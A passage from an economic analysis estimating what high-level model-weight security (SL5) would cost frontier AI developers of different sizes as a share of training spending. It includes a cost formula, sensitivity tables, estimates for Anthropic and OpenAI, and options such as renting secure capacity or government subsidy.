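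Mitch and colleagues point out that there are few frontier AI developers, which makes tailored rules more practical than in health care, where the privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. A regulator could agree a plan with each developer and drop requirements that didn't suit the developer's sites. The regulator would have much less room to reduce the number of security layers for a small developer.

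## Security cost per dollar of training, worked out for three firm sizes

A firm's security share is the sum of the five kinds of cost, each measured against its training spending:

share = *F*/*K* + *nG*/*K* + *v* + *hH*/*K* + *d*.

*K* is yearly training spending, and *F* is the firm-level fixed cost per year. The firm has *n* secure sites that cost *G* each and *H* employees who each add *h* to the cost. The per-compute rate *v* is the security cost added to each dollar of computing, and the slowdown rate *d* is the fraction of research output that the firm loses to security rules.

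Only the first term is sure to shrink as *K* grows. The site and staff terms shrink if the firm adds sites and people more slowly than it adds computing. As before, the rates *v* and *d* set a minimum for the share.

*K* has to include experiments, because they account for most of the spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. Dividing security spending by the cost of those runs alone would have made OpenAI's security share about ten times as large.

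### Three firms with placeholder costs

To show how the formula behaves, the first calculation uses round placeholder values: *F* = $300 million, *G* = $200 million, *v* = 5 percent, *h* = $50,000 and *d* = 0.

| | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Secure sites | 1 | 3 | 15 |
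| Firm-level fixed cost | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Sites | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Computing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Staff | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Slowdown | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Security share | 60% | 16% | 8.8% |

The large firm's share is about a seventh of the small firm's, and most of the drop occurs between $1 billion and $10 billion. Over that range the share falls by 44 percentage points, 27 of which come from the fixed cost. Between $10 billion and $100 billion it falls by only 7.2 points, and sites account for slightly more of that drop than the fixed cost does.

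The $200 million per site is the weakest placeholder. At Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the small firm's computing fills one site of about 118 megawatts, while the large firm's 15 sites average nearly 800 megawatts each. Using the same security cost for sites of both sizes makes little sense if most of the money goes to construction. The 50 percent building premium in the earlier example costs $650,000 per megawatt per year, or $76 million a year for the small firm's site and about $510 million a year for an average site at the large firm.

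The shares also depend on whether the $200 million is a yearly cost or a one-time construction cost. If it is a construction cost, Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for buildings converts it to $26 million a year, and the three shares would be 42.6, 10.8 and 6.2 percent.

### Better-supported values

The estimates in the earlier sections allow a second attempt. They still depend on assumed salaries and prices, but each has a stated basis.

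The fixed cost *F* falls to $150 million. This consists of $70 million for the minimum security team and its outside testers, $60 million for security design that the firm partly repeats for each new generation of chips, and a $20 million allowance for adapting the firm's own training software and checking suppliers.

The site cost *G* falls to $20 million because construction is counted in the per-compute rate instead. Most of the $20 million pays for guards, who cost $8.8 million a year for ten posts and more at the largest sites. The rest pays for escorts, second technicians, alarms and inspections.

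The per-compute rate *v* triples to about 15 percent. The secure building adds 7.6 percent to the yearly cost of all the firm's computing. Only machines in a Weight Enclave need encryption, which adds 12 percent (the loss in one of the training tests), and shielded racks, which add about 2 percent. If half the computing takes place in an enclave, the total is 14.6 percent.

Vetting and monitoring cost about $11,400 per person if everyone works in a Red Zone. RAND's 5 percent rule for security staff adds $25,000 for each employee beyond the first 2,400. The estimate keeps *d* at zero for now because nobody has measured it, though the true figure is surely higher.

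| | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-level fixed cost | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Sites | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Computing | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Staff | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Security share | 33.1% | 18.0% | 15.8% |

The large firm still has the lowest share, but its gap with the small firm shrinks from 51 percentage points to 17, and its gap with the middle firm from 7.2 to 2.2. Much of this narrowing comes from assigning construction costs to computing instead of to sites.

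### Where current developers fall

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing are the best public evidence of what a frontier developer spends. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In the third quarter, these costs were 58 percent of revenue (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, 2026), so these costs came to nearly $10 billion in three months.

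These totals include the cost of running models for customers, which *K* excludes. Using press reports of the company's own projections, Epoch AI puts 2025 costs at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. The sum, $6.8 billion, is close to the roughly $7.3 billion implied by *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

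The split has probably changed since then. In 2025 inference cost 60 percent of revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 all of Anthropic's computing cost a smaller share of revenue than that. If half of 2026 computing spending goes to training, and the fourth quarter costs the same as the third, *K* is about $14 billion for the year.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's total computing bill triples each year. If research spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $15 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is possible, since the company spent $34 billion in total that year (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The 2026 figure is better treated as an upper limit, because customers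 have probably taken up a growing share of OpenAI's chips.

Headcounts are less precise. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* described OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 as having thousands of full-time staff, though fewer than Google DeepMind, and cautions that reports don't always count staff the same way. The numbers of staff and sites in the next table are therefore assumptions, and the shares are based on the better-supported values.

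| Developer and year | Training spending | Assumed staff | Assumed sites | Security share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | At most $433 million | 300 | 1 | 55% or more |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 2,500 | 2 | 19% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 2,500 | 2 | 20% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About $14 billion | 5,000 | 5 | 18% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | At most $45 billion | 8,000 | 10 | 16% or more |

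The $433 million for 2023, also from You's analysis, is Anthropic's whole computing bill, so training cost less. These shares show what SL5 would cost firms with such budgets. The firms' actual security spending is probably far lower.

The two companies' shares for 2026 are only about two percentage points apart, and they have similar amounts of hardware. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had more than a million, which would put OpenAI's total at less than twice Anthropic's. Neither company gets much of a security advantage over the other from its size.

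Security costs a newcomer much more per training dollar. In 2023 Anthropic would have had to spend at least 55 cents on security for every dollar of training. A developer that spends $200 million a year and employs 500 people would have to spend $1.03. Such a firm could hardly fund SL5 itself, though it may not have a model that needs it.

On these figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, the $100 billion firm doesn't exist yet, but it may soon. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $448 billion that fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $107 billion a year. If half of that paid for training, *K* would average a little over $50 billion. OpenAI raised its computing target from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both companies are on the flat part of the curve, where further growth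 barely changes security's share of training spending.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one of the better-supported values and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed cost doubles to $300 million | 48.1% | 19.5% | 15.9% |
| Site cost rises to $200 million | 51.1% | 23.4% | 18.5% |
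| Per-compute rate halves to 7.5% | 25.6% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| All computing moves into enclaves, so the rate is 22% | 40.1% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Staff doubles | 34.3% | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Research slows by 10% | 43.1% | 28.0% | 25.8% |

The fixed cost matters most to the small firm, while the per-compute rate and the slowdown matter most to the large one. Doubling the fixed cost adds 15 percentage points at the small firm and 0.15 at the large one. Halving the per-compute rate saves 7.5 points at every firm, but that is nearly half of the large firm's security bill.

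A 10 percent slowdown adds ten percentage points to each firm's share. The gap between the small and large firms stays at 17 points, but the ratio of their shares falls from 2.1 to 1.7. The slowdown costs the large firm $10 billion a year, more than sixty times the fixed cost. An error of one percentage point in *d* changes that firm's costs more than expanding its security team from 100 people to 500 would.

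Staff numbers make so little difference that the vague headcounts above do little harm. Doubling the middle firm's staff to 8,000 adds 1.4 points.

The site term is the cost of a site divided by the average training spending per site. In the placeholder example, that average rises from $1 billion at the small firm to $3.3 billion at the middle firm and $6.7 billion at the large firm, so the term falls from 20 to 6 to 3 percent. The term would stop falling if average spending per site stopped rising. If the large firm had 30 sites instead of 15, it would average $3.3 billion per site, the same as the middle firm. Its site term would then be 6 percent, and its total share would be 11.8 percent.

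Anthropic's recent deals give some reason to expect many sites. It has signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese news article relaying reporting by The Information. Amazon and Google are to provide 11 gigawatts of this. The rest comes from various suppliers and includes a 401-megawatt data centre in Kentucky and at least 460 megawatts from the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale. The large firm would need about 29 sites if each were the size of the one in Kentucky.

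Offices also count as sites, since Thiergart and colleagues hold them to the same rules as data centres. A small firm with one data centre and one secure office in another city therefore has two sites. Each site is assumed to cost $20 million, though an office with few entrances would probably need fewer guards than a data centre. At that cost, the office adds two percentage points to the small firm's share and 0.02 points to the large firm's.

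### Protecting a small enclave

A firm can cut every term of the formula by protecting less. Suppose each firm puts a tenth of its computing in a secure building, all of it inside a Weight Enclave, and leaves the rest in ordinary data centres. OpenAI's final training runs used roughly that fraction of its computing in 2024.

The per-compute rate falls to about 2.2 percent. The middle firm needs one secure site and the large firm needs three. Only the people near the enclave need the strictest vetting: 100 at the small firm, 200 at the middle firm and 1,000 at the large one. The fixed cost, *F*, falls the least, because the firm still needs its minimum team. If the cost of design and supplier work halves, *F* falls from $150 million to $110 million.

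| | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with half the computing in enclaves and the rest in secure buildings | 33.1% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Share with only a tenth protected | 15.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Narrowing the scope of protection saves all three firms money, but the large firm saves proportionally more. Its security spending as a share of training cost drops from about half of the small firm's share to about a sixth. This is because a narrow scope removes most of the costs that grow with computing but keeps the cost of the minimum team, which is largest relative to training cost at the small firm. The gap between the two firms' shares still narrows from 17 percentage points to 13.

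A tenth may be too little, because fine-tuning and research on the finished model also have to happen inside the enclave. Some of OpenAI's other research computing in 2024 went to generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train later models. If a protected model writes the text, that work belongs in the enclave too.

Protecting the weights also means securing the machines that serve customers, whose cost isn't included in *K*. The secure building, shielded racks and a 3 percent encryption loss would add 12.6 percent to the cost of inference. For Anthropic, which spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, that comes to $340 million, or 8.3 percent of the $4.1 billion it spent on training. The three-firm example omits this cost, so its shares are too low for any firm that runs its protected models for the public.

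### A falling share and a rising total

With the better-supported values, the small firm pays $331 million a year for security, the middle firm $1.8 billion and the large firm $15.8 billion. The large firm pays less per dollar of training than the small one but 48 times as much in total, even though a state may want both firms' models equally badly.

Growth also doesn't make each added dollar of computing much cheaper to protect. When the middle firm becomes the large firm, its training spending rises by $90 billion and its security bill by $14 billion, or 15.5 cents for each added dollar. This is slightly less than the 18 cents it paid on average before. The saving comes from spreading the existing fixed costs over more computing, and soon little further saving is possible.

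The elasticity of security spending is 0.73 between the small and middle firms and 0.94 between the middle and large ones. The first figure is close to the 0.76 for ordinary Canadian firms that spend anything on cybersecurity, but this is probably a coincidence, because the threats are so different.

The difference between share and total also matters to a government that wants to protect its country's models. Ten middle firms would together spend $18.0 billion a year on security, while one firm with the same total training budget would spend $15.8 billion. Merging them would save $2.2 billion a year, about 2 percent of the $100 billion they spend on training. With the placeholder values, the saving would be $7.2 billion. But merging would also give an attacking state's spies one target to study rather than ten, and a single successful theft could expose much more.

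### What could reverse the result

The large firm's advantage over the middle firm is 2.2 percent of its training spending, or $2.2 billion a year. If the large firm alone faced extra costs above that amount, its security costs would be a larger share of training spending than the middle firm's. Extra costs would have to reach $17.4 billion a year to erase its advantage over the small firm too, which is hard to imagine unless security slows large firms down far more than small ones.

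A larger firm may well face more attacks. If each top-priority operation has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four independent operations succeeds is 18.5 percent. To bring that back to 5 percent, the firm would have to reduce each operation's chance to about 1.3 percent. Nobody knows what that would cost, but $2.2 billion would pay for 4,400 more specialists at $500,000 each, compared with the 500 security staff the large firm has under RAND's rule. More attacks could reverse the ranking if defending against them required extra shielding or stricter procedures across all the firm's computing, but probably not if it only required a larger team.

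Extra sites could close the gap only if each one is expensive. At $20 million per site, the large firm would need 110 more, bringing its total to 125, with an average of 94 megawatts each. With the placeholder values, where each site costs $200 million and the gap is 7.2 points, 36 more would be enough. The average site would have about 230 megawatts, which is smaller than the Kentucky site.

Small differences in the two rates are a greater threat to the large firm's advantage. It would lose that advantage if encryption reduced its output inside enclaves by 16.4 percent and the middle firm's by 12 percent. That could happen because the large firm's runs would be far bigger than any of the training tests. An extra slowdown of 2.2 percent would have the same effect, and in the earlier example of a firm whose enclaves can't share a training run, the loss was 4 percent even when the second site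 had other useful work.

Serving customers might also raise the larger firm's security cost per dollar of training more than the middle firm's. At a rate of 12.6 percent, each extra dollar of inference per dollar of training adds 12.6 cents to that cost. If the middle firm spends half as much on inference as on training, and the large firm spends equal amounts, the large firm's cost rises 6.3 cents more. The effect could reverse, though. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to create more of their value by doing research inside the firm than by serving customers, in which case the leading firms might turn their chips back to research.

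Long contracts could make a large firm slow to adapt. Deutscher reports that in June Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing over a decade, 80 percent of it under contracts that the company can't cancel or that make it pay for unused capacity. If a developer had to move protected work to new secure buildings, leaving idle rented halls that took up a twentieth of its training budget, it would lose five cents of every training dollar. It could use those halls for less sensitive work if it had enough.

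The number of suppliers could also matter, mainly for a mid-sized firm. The Chinese article names at least eight companies that provide Anthropic with computing or data centres. If eight suppliers each had to design their own secure facility at a fixed cost of $100 million a year, and charged all of it to a firm with $10 billion in training spending, that firm's security costs would rise by eight points to 26 percent of its training spending. At the large firm, the same $800 million would add 0.8 points. A developer can limit this cost by keeping its protected work with one or two suppliers or by building its own facilities. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres as well as rent.

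### What secure capacity would have to cost to rent

Renting could help the small firm most, because a cloud company that built an SL5 campus could spread the cost of the design, the guards and part of the expert team over several tenants. Large developers also rent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

The small firm couldn't outsource all of its security, because RAND's rules keep outsiders away from the weights at SL4 and above. If it keeps a reduced team for $50 million a year and still pays $11 million for vetting and monitoring, those two items equal 6.1 percent of its training spending. Building its own secure site would bring its security costs to 33.1 percent of training spending, so renting costs less if the total surcharge for secure capacity, including output lost to encryption, is below 27 percent of that spending.

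A landlord could probably offer that. Its per-compute costs would be 15 percent, the same as any owner's. If ten small firms shared a campus of 1.2 gigawatts, fixed costs of $100 million and site costs of $40 million would add 1.4 percent to each tenant's bill. With a profit margin, the surcharge might be 18 percent. The small firm's share would then be 24.1 percent, halving the large firm's advantage to about eight points.

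The surcharge would have to fall to 9.7 percent to eliminate the advantage. No commercial provider would offer that rate for long, because it is below the provider's own costs. The remaining gap comes mostly from the cost of the small firm's own security team.

A short lease could remove the advantage of renting. SpaceX rents servers to Anthropic under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but according to the Chinese article either side can end it with 90 days' notice. A landlord that had to recover a security premium of $5 million per megawatt over a three-year lease, at 6 percent interest, would charge about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. This is 22 percent of the yearly cost of the computing, compared with 7.6 percent when the owner can spread the premium over the life of the building. Under the three-year lease the surcharge would be about 32 percent, and the small firm would do better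 to build its own facility if it could raise the money. Small firms can therefore rent secure capacity cheaply only if landlords expect to find another tenant that wants the same protection.

A government could close the gap with a subsidy. Paying the small firm's fixed cost of $150 million a year would bring its share down to 18.1 percent, almost the same as the middle firm's. Lowering it to the large firm's share would take $174 million a year. Subsidising three such developers at that level would cost a country about $520 million a year, far less than the "tens of billions" it would cost to build full-scale secure data centres under Nevo's programme.
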